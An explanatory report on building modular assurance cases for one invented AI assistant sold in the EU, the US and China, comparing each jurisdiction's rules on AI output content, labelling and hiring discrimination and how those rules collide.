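# Modular assurance arguments for one AI system deployed under several national rule sets

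## Assurance cases and the claim that an AI system is ethically acceptable

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property has usually been safety. An engineer who wants permission to run a signalling system or a reactor sets out why it is acceptably safe, under what conditions and on what evidence, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in the argument. More recently, researchers have applied the method to the broader claim that using a particular AI system is ethically acceptable. That claim is harder to support when a company offers one system in several jurisdictions (such as countries, US states or the European Union) whose rules on content and fairness differ.

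The method developed in industries where failures can kill people. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to formally adopt safety cases, as Porter, Habli and colleagues recount in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The automotive standard ISO 26262 also requires safety cases, because car electronics and their supply chains had become so complex. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add aerospace and nuclear power to these industries, and note that leading frontier AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

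### Claim, argument, evidence and context

In an assurance case, a claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to believe. Evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as a test report, a dataset audit or a survey of users. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through narrower claims that are easier to check. Context is the stated assumptions, definitions and limits within which the author makes the claim.

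The context of a claim affects which evidence can support it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* attaches two different contexts to the same claim, that a system is explainable to users. In one, the users are healthcare professionals triaging patients in a hospital. In the other, they are patients with a smartphone app. A study showing that clinicians understand the system's uncertainty estimates would support the claim considerably in the hospital context but hardly at all in the app context.

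Many authors draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind of element its own shape. A small fragment, made up here for a train door, needs only four of them:

- a rectangle, the top goal (GSN's word for a claim): "The door is acceptably safe to operate";
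- a rounded box beside it, the context: "Stations where the platform is level with the carriage floor";
- a second rectangle below, a supporting goal: "The closing door stops before it injures a passenger caught in it";
- a circle at the bottom, the solution (GSN's word for a reference to evidence): "Report of closing-force tests".

Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and run from the top goal to the supporting goal, and from there to the circle. A hollow-headed arrow means "in context of" and runs from the top goal to the rounded box. An author can also put a parallelogram, called a strategy, between the two rectangles to explain the inference, for instance "Argument over each way in which the door can hurt somebody". Writing down that strategy would make a gap in this fragment obvious, because a door can also fly open at speed and the diagram doesn't cover that.

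The notation is mainly for exposing such gaps. By drawing the arrow, the author asserts that the supporting goal is enough to establish the top one, and the reader can dispute this. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. A tidy diagram can also hide a missing argument. GSN permits evidence (a circle) directly under a claim (a rectangle), but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises a framework for frontier AI in which the sweeping claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning in between.

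For a system deployed in several countries, the most important rule of the notation is that the context attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, and nothing in that argument may contradict it. If the train moves to a line with low platforms, someone has to review the entire fragment again, even though the door has not changed.

### From physical safety to ethics

Some of the earliest work on ethical assurance cases concerned autonomous vehicles. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Menon and Alexander (2017) proposed a method for arguing that a vehicle's behaviour has the ethical characteristics its makers want. They developed it further in a later paper, *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. UK law requires the makers of a system to reduce its overall risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but designs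 that meet this test can distribute the risk differently. For example, a more sensitive object detector misses fewer obstacles but also makes the vehicle brake for ones that aren't there, which raises the chance of a collision. A designer who chooses between such designs is deciding who carries which risk, and Menon and Alexander start from the observation that engineers have historically had no mechanism for recording the ethical reasons for that choice.

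Menon and Alexander's remedy borrows from UK defence standards. The developer defines ethics requirements, preserves their intent when turning them into detailed design requirements, shows that the finished vehicle satisfies them, and watches for new behaviour that conflicts with them. Menon and Alexander leave the choice of ethical principles to the developer, but they assume that the vehicle complies with the UK Human Rights Act and the other national laws that implement the European Convention on Human Rights. They also note that societies differ in what behaviour they count as ethically acceptable. So one of the first ethics assurance cases already included a premise about regional law. A team using it in the United States or China, neither of which is a party to the Convention, would have to replace that premise.

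Assurance cases have also been used outside the vehicle industry. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists fairness among the top-level goals that a case can serve. One supporting claim it gives is that the quantity a model predicts does not itself reflect structural discrimination. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) developed this approach into a general method for data-driven technologies, and *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to the claim that a clinical decision-support system is fair. These cases mostly address one ethical property at a time. A fair system can still be useless or intrusive, and separate cases give a decision-maker no way to weigh these properties against one another.

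### The principles-based pattern

Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas aim to supply that overall judgement with an argument pattern, a reusable template that a team fills in for its own system. Its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose in a particular setting will be ethically acceptable. They draw on the social contract theory of the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon to define use as acceptable if "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". "Reasonably" is a normative word here. Somebody will object to almost anything, so an objection counts only if it is reasonable, coming from a person who is also looking for terms that others could accept.

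The argument is based on four principles from medical ethics, which Porter and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. Beneficence requires that the service benefit those it affects, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Non-maleficence requires that it cause no unjustified harm, whether by collision, by filming passers-by, or by failing to detect some pedestrians because the training data underrepresented people like them. Respect for human autonomy requires, among other things, that the taxi neither deceive nor unduly nudge people, that they can consent or opt out, and that somebody can stop it when it malfunctions. The team records its findings for each group under these three principles in a table.

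Justice, the fourth principle, directly supports the top claim. To assess it, the team first uses the three tables to look for intolerable combinations of roles. No group may bear risk and receive nothing, so pedestrians need some benefit, and taxi drivers who may lose their work need meaningful compensation. The team then asks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance by leaving out disabled passengers or making affordable transport harder for low-income residents to reach. A plan that passes both checks goes to a group of specialists and affected people or their representatives. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal judgements, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Transparency has a supporting role (hence "4+1" principles), because the whole process depends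 on people having access to truthful, relevant information about the system and its makers' decisions.

The pattern has several weaknesses that its creators acknowledge, including the lack of a settled way to measure psychological harm or undue constraint on autonomy. They also respond to the complaint that ethical principles are too abstract to guide engineers and too weak to bind companies. They argue that these principles are not the only route to acceptable systems, but give a workable structure for judgement. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the pattern to Dora, an AI system that telephones patients of the UK's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery. Four workshops identified an unexpected risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians, which is some evidence that the pattern helps people find risks. But the participants had written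 the paper themselves, some of them worked for Dora's developer, and sessions with a wider range of stakeholders were still to come. The exercise shows much less about whether the finished argument would persuade a patient.

York researchers have since built the pattern into a larger scheme that covers general-purpose models as well as narrow ones (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*).

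### What changes at a border

Porter and colleagues tie the top claim to five explicit contextual statements: the definition of "ethically acceptable", the purpose, the usage, the description of the system, and the intended context. For the robo-taxi, the intended context includes the relevant features of the environment and the population, the usual flow of traffic and pedestrians, and the limits of the service area. *E-LENS* (2025) similarly defines an ethics assurance case as a justification for a specific system and its application, and Habli and his co-authors count sensitivity to context among the long-established norms of safety assurance.

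Suppose the operator ships the same taxis, with the same software, to a city in another country. Engineers know how to handle and test for some of the changes in context, such as different road markings or weather. Other changes affect the ethical argument. Whether benefit and risk are distributed equitably depends on which inequalities the new city already has. Porter and colleagues allow trusted regulators to consent on behalf of passers-by who cannot consent individually, and the new city has different regulators. The legal judgements that go into the final deliberation come from different law. Porter and colleagues also leave open for debate what counts as an "undue" constraint on autonomy, and the new city may reach a different answer. The top claim could therefore be true in the first city and false in the second, even though the software is the same.

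The claim that a system is "acceptably safe" has always depended on a norm, and that norm can be national, as with the British test of reasonable practicability. Claims of ethical acceptability seem to differ in how their norms can conflict. A manufacturer facing two limits on braking distance can satisfy both by building to the stricter one. With norms about what a system may say, or how it may compare people, there may be no stricter option, because one jurisdiction can require what another forbids.

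A second complication is that the test in the pattern is normative, so local approval or disapproval does not by itself settle whether the claim is true. A company might prefer the simpler "guideline-based" argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which infers acceptability from compliance with a recognised framework, and use local law as the framework. Whether local norms can determine ethical acceptability in this way is disputed.

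### An invented assistant

The example used from here on is invented. A company trains one language model and sells it as an assistant with two uses. Members of the public ask it questions on any subject, including medicine, history and politics. Employers give it a job description and a set of applications, and it ranks the applicants and explains each ranking in a sentence. The company offers the assistant in the European Union, the United States and China. At first, the software is the same everywhere, and its behaviour does not depend on where the user is.

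Someone who asks the assistant a question has chosen to use it, although the answer may be about a third person who has not. But job applicants usually have not chosen to use it, and may not know that software ranked them. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranks near the bottom comes close to bearing risk without benefit, which is not allowed under the principles-based pattern. The company would have to say what those applicants get in return, perhaps a faster decision or a right to human review.

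The company's top goal is "For answering general questions and ranking job applicants, the use of the assistant will be ethically acceptable within the intended context." It has to draw this goal three times, each with a different rounded context box, because each market has its own population and its own rule set, meaning the laws, standards and official guidance that bind the system there at a given date. In GSN, each context box applies to everything beneath the goal it is attached to. Three views differ on how much of the argument beneath the goal can stay the same across the markets.

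One view is that the company should hold the assistant to a single standard in every market and make a single assurance case for it. Another is that the company should keep a shared argument and add a module for each jurisdiction, which is a part of the case with its own claims, evidence and context. The third is that the company should build a separate system for each market, each with its own case.

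## What the EU, the US and China require of an AI system's content

The more the rules differ between markets, the less of its argument the company can share between them. Rules on content cover what a system may output, which questions it must answer and what labels its output must carry. The EU regulates content mainly by making companies disclose AI output and install safeguards. In the United States, the Constitution leaves governments little room to dictate content, so the federal government makes its most specific demands as a customer. China regulates the answers themselves and has published pass marks for them.

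### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) distinguishes the provider, who puts a system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The company is the provider of the assistant, and an employer who uses it to rank applicants is a deployer. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *You Talkin' to Me*, counts four separate transparency obligations in Article 50, all of which have applied since 2 August 2026.

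Providers have two of the duties. They must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and they must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable way so that software can recognise them, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Deployers have the other two. They must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and they must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. The deepfake duty is lighter for satire, fiction and art, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

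A notice at the top of the chat window is enough to tell users that they are talking to software, but marking the assistant's text is harder. File metadata is lost when somebody copies a paragraph into an email, so a provider of text may need a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can pick up. Editing or translating the text weakens the pattern, and a one-sentence explanation of an applicant's ranking may be too short to hold one. The Act requires robust and reliable marking only as far as is technically feasible, so the company would have to argue what is feasible.

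The start date of the EU marking duty depends on when the company launched the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to give systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. A system launched on or after 2 August must mark its output from the first day. The chatbot notice and the deepfake label have no grace period.

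The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) refers companies to them for the detail. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the code of practice on marking is voluntary. The preamble to the Omnibus itself states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code therefore has some evidence for the claim "the assistant marks its output as EU law requires", but still has to argue for it.

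The Omnibus also added a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the ban to a scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. (The scandal concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.)

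A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban by selling a system for which such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct any misuse that comes to light. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The rule on intimate images does not cover cartoons or anything made with the person's consent.

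The assistant writes only text, so the ban does not affect it yet. If the company added an image generator, it would need something close to an assurance case. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so the provider has to produce evidence that its safeguards work and defend its own threshold for a sufficient reduction.

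The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, adds duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT must now assess and mitigate the systemic risks it creates, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Under the DSA, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and minors. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while the law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, puts it in January 2027. The dates may differ because the DSA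 gives a service four months from the day the Commission notifies it.

It is not yet clear what this means for the content of a chatbot's answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision unfolds. The DSA also leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to the member states. In Germany, for example, publicly denying the Holocaust is a crime. An EU module in the company's case would therefore need to address national law as well as EU law.

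### The United States

The US First Amendment forbids government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts presume that a law singling out speech for its content is invalid unless the government shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The amendment does not protect a few categories of speech, including defamation, fraud, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge relied on the First Amendment to block most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services.

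US courts have not settled whether a language model's output counts as speech. The Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A year later, in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Whichever way courts decide that question, the First Amendment binds governments, not companies, so an American user has no constitutional right to an answer from the assistant. The company may refuse to answer, or label or filter content, in the United States for its own reasons or to match a rule it has to follow elsewhere.

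The US federal Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act targets people who publish the images and platforms that host them, whereas the new EU ban also applies to companies that sell the image generators.

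The most detailed federal demands on a model's answers come from an executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order directs agency heads to buy only language models that meet two principles, as the White House explains in *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A company that sells nothing to the federal government has no duty under the order.

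Agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) when they apply the order. This memorandum of 11 December 2025 tells them to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. If the company sold the assistant to an agency, it would have to hand over at least four things:

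- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask for more, including the types of output that the company's filters restrict, any training done outside the United States, and any change made to comply with a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The last item would cover changes made for the EU, China or California. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises vendors to read the new clauses with that risk in mind (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it, so a US module that cites it needs an expiry date.

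In July 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that would reach well beyond federal purchasing. Under it, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The statement would rest on an existing ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which applies to sales to the public. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the statement carries out a presidential order about state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs, and it singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The State Attorneys General (2026) who responded dispute both the reasoning and the law. They argue that models are biased to begin with, that removing unlawful bias is part of making them work, and that state and federal rules can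 coexist. The statement would give the FTC's interpretation of the statute, and a court could interpret it differently.

### China

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These rules clearly cover the assistant's question-answering, but they may not cover its ranking of applicants, because the company sells that use only to employers.

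The Measures are short, and the detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). A site that sells Chinese standards lists it as "recommended", so it is not binding in itself. But regulators designed it to support the filing procedure, and a provider that ignored it would probably find filing difficult. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements than the Measures.

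The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern violations of socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services, including medical information, which the assistant also provides. The provider builds banks of questions around these risks and updates them at least once a month. It then has to pass three tests:

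- **Content.** The bank holds at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
- **Questions to refuse.** The bank holds at least 500 questions, and the testers draw at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
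- **Questions to answer.** This bank also holds at least 500 questions, of which the testers draw at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

Only the 90% figure is in the main body of the standard. The two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. The body requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

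The third test matters a great deal to a foreign company, because an assistant that declines all questions about Chinese politics would fail it. The model has to answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and its answers must also avoid the listed risks.

The State Administration for Market Regulation defines "model-generated content" as the original output of the model, before any other processing, and applies the 90% threshold to that. Filtering out bad answers before they reach the user therefore doesn't help a model pass the content test. If the model fails, the company would have to change the model or its instructions, at least for China. The standard also requires a provider to sample each source of training data and exclude any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

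However, a 90% pass mark is not very strict. A model could give 100 prohibited answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass, although the questions are chosen to provoke such answers. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, also doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how competitive and fast-moving China's AI industry is. A pass is therefore evidence of how a model behaves on a particular set of questions, but it is little help in predicting how the authorities would react to a single embarrassing answer.

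China has separate rules on labelling. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video in many kinds of service, including chatbots. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata of files. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must make the user's own labelling duties clear and keep a log for at least six months.

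Rules on services that imitate a human personality followed on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies prepared for the rules by disabling custom human-like agents. A December 2025 draft included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. An assistant that only answers questions may fall outside these rules, but one that has a name and a personality and regularly asks about the user's day probably would not.

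### Three kinds of difference

It helps to sort these differences by what the company would have to do to comply everywhere, because only some are easy to handle.

**Some rule sets impose the same duty at different strictness.** Marking AI-generated content is an example. The EU requires a machine-readable mark, even on text. China requires a visible label as well and prescribes what the metadata must contain. US federal law requires neither, but a California law that applies from 2 August 2026 requires large providers to embed a mark in images, video and audio. Neither the EU nor China forbids what the other requires, so the company can satisfy both by applying both sets of marks. This resembles the two limits on braking distance, except that the company has to combine the requirements instead of choosing the stricter one.

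Some duties apply in only one jurisdiction. If the assistant reached 45 million monthly users in the EU, for example, the company would have to assess the assistant's systemic risks under the DSA. The United States and China neither require nor forbid that assessment, so the company can do it for the EU without changing the rest of its assurance case, unless the assessment leads it to change the assistant's behaviour.

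**One country can require what another forbids or penalises.** For example, no single answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is safe with both the Chinese and US governments. The Chinese standard does not mention the subject, but a frank answer would risk breaching the rules on national image and social stability, and Chinese chatbots routinely either refuse to discuss it or give the official account. Giving either response to a US federal agency would violate the truth-seeking principle, and the agency could eventually end the contract.

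This last conflict arises for a company that wants to sell to both the US federal government and the Chinese market with a system that behaves the same everywhere. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, because the exception for judgements that users can readily see applies to the neutrality principle, not to truth-seeking. The company can avoid the conflict by giving up federal sales, since no general US law obliges it to answer. It could also leave the Chinese market or give different answers in different markets. The last option works only if the Chinese behaviour stays in China, and even then a federal agency may ask what the company changed.

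Other alleged conflicts are weaker. Companies can use disclosure to avoid the one that the FTC's proposal suggests between federal consumer law and state laws against biased outputs. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that, under the proposal, a company can repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously disclose that its system prioritises certain objectives over what users request or expect. A company that obeys a state's rule and discloses how it does so should therefore satisfy both governments, although users could find the disclosures tiresome.

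The company can also apply EU content rules to its own product in the US without breaking US law, even though a US legislature that copied one of those rules might well lose in court on free speech grounds. The EU itself describes its ban on intimate imagery as a justified interference with freedom of expression. German law on Holocaust denial doesn't conflict with US law for the company either. The assistant can decline to write denialist propaganda in every country, and a truthful answer about the Holocaust also satisfies the US federal purchasing principles.

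| Matter | EU | United States | China | What it means for one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI output | Machine-readable mark, including on text | No federal duty; California law covers images, video and audio | Visible label and metadata | Different strictness; combine the marks |
| Intimate images without consent | Ban on systems without adequate safeguards, from 2 December 2026 | Crime to publish; platforms remove within 48 hours | Obscenity and unauthorised use of a likeness are listed risks | Different strictness; block everywhere |
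| Systemic-risk assessment | Services with 45 million monthly users | None | None of this kind | One place only; no collision |
| Set banks of test questions | None | None | 90% safe answers; 95% and 5% refusal rates | One place only; running the tests causes no collision |
| Political and historical answers | Some national limits, such as on Holocaust denial | Truth-seeking and neutrality, for federal purchases only | Must answer many questions, within political limits | Real collision if behaviour is identical everywhere; avoidable by varying it or giving up a customer |
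| Undisclosed ideological steering | No specific rule | Deceptive under the FTC's proposal | Output must uphold core socialist values | Avoidable in the US through disclosure |

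## What the EU, the US and China require of an AI system's fairness

Fairness rules matter most for the assistant's second use, ranking job applicants. An employer who rejects people because of their race or sex breaks the law in all three markets. The rules differ on rankings that unintentionally disadvantage a group, and on what the company may do about them.

### Intended and unintended discrimination

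EU law separates direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. If the assistant took points off every application from a woman, an employer who relied on it would be discriminating directly and have very few defences.

A criterion that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Suppose the assistant rewards unbroken employment. Women take career breaks to look after children more often than men do, so the criterion pushes them down the ranking. Without that justification, using it is unlawful even if the employer did not mean to exclude women.

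US law has a similar pair of concepts. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient business justification. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

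The EU's categories of direct and indirect discrimination don't exactly match the US categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact, so the same behaviour by a language model can be classified differently. A model might infer from a women's football club on a CV that the applicant is a woman, and mark her down without anyone at the company or the employer knowing. An EU court could call that direct discrimination, which requires no intent. In the United States, her lawyers would probably find disparate impact easier to prove than disparate treatment.

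The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or passes in aptitude tests for jobs in its better-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet this requirement (Paretti, 2025, *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). The Court found that neither the diploma nor the tests had much to do with job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

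### The European Union

Equality law already applies to employers who use the assistant. The AI Act will add duties for the company, because it classes systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. A provider of such a system must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July, moved the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. If the company lawfully puts the assistant on the EU market before then, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. That exemption may not last long, since a company that regularly replaces the underlying language model will sooner or later make a significant change.

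To find out whether the assistant disadvantages an ethnic minority, somebody has to know which applicants belong to it. EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias on those grounds is easier.) The Omnibus moved the AI Act's exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a, which lets a provider of a high-risk system process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

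- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
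- the provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare for the 2027 duties. The Omnibus also extended it to employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, without obliging them to run tests. In January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited (National Law Review, 2026). The final text kept the words "strictly necessary", and the conditions are no looser than before, but far more organisations may now handle the data. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) lists the safeguards for special-category data among those that the Omnibus weakens or complicates.

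Employers hold the applications, so the ban on sharing prevents the company from collecting everybody's ethnicity records and testing them together. Each employer can test the assistant on its own applicants, but a small employer may have too few from any one minority to learn much. The company could instead ask employers for each group's totals, such as "140 of 400 selected", provided that the groups are large enough that the totals don't identify anybody.

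The AI Act lets member states add to these duties by keeping or introducing rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The United States

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with "business necessity". Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. The company may be sued along with its customers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications, as an agent of the employers that used the software.

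For the first step, employers and their advisers often use the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by studying whether it predicts job performance.

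The current US administration is trying to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", in the words of an April 2025 executive order quoted in Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then planned to close, by 30 September 2025, almost all its pending cases based solely on disparate impact, leaving complainants to sue on their own.

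In June 2026 the Justice Department went further in an opinion for the EEOC. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Under the opinion, a disparity matters only for detecting likely intentional discrimination, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job.

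On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines, which is projected to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that this removes employers' usual guide to justifying a selection procedure, but that they must still justify it. An agency cannot repeal a statute, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. Private applicants can still sue under Title VII, so the company's US module should cite the statute as its authority.

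State laws are changing in different ways. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state replaced it in May. The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). For decisions made from 1 January 2027, it focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

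In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. From June 2027 the Act will also codify disparate-impact liability in employment generally. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools, and fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable.

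Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although it would be giving a rejected applicant much of the evidence for the first step of a Title VII case.

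### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, train models and provide services. The grounds include ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. This clause, like the content rules in the Measures, may not apply to the rankings.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is more useful for the rankings. It requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and their results to be fair and just. If a decision has a major effect on somebody's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. A rejected applicant would have a good argument that losing a job opportunity is such an effect. The law generally requires separate consent to process sensitive information,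 such as religious belief or health, and has no equivalent of Article 4a's special permission for bias testing.

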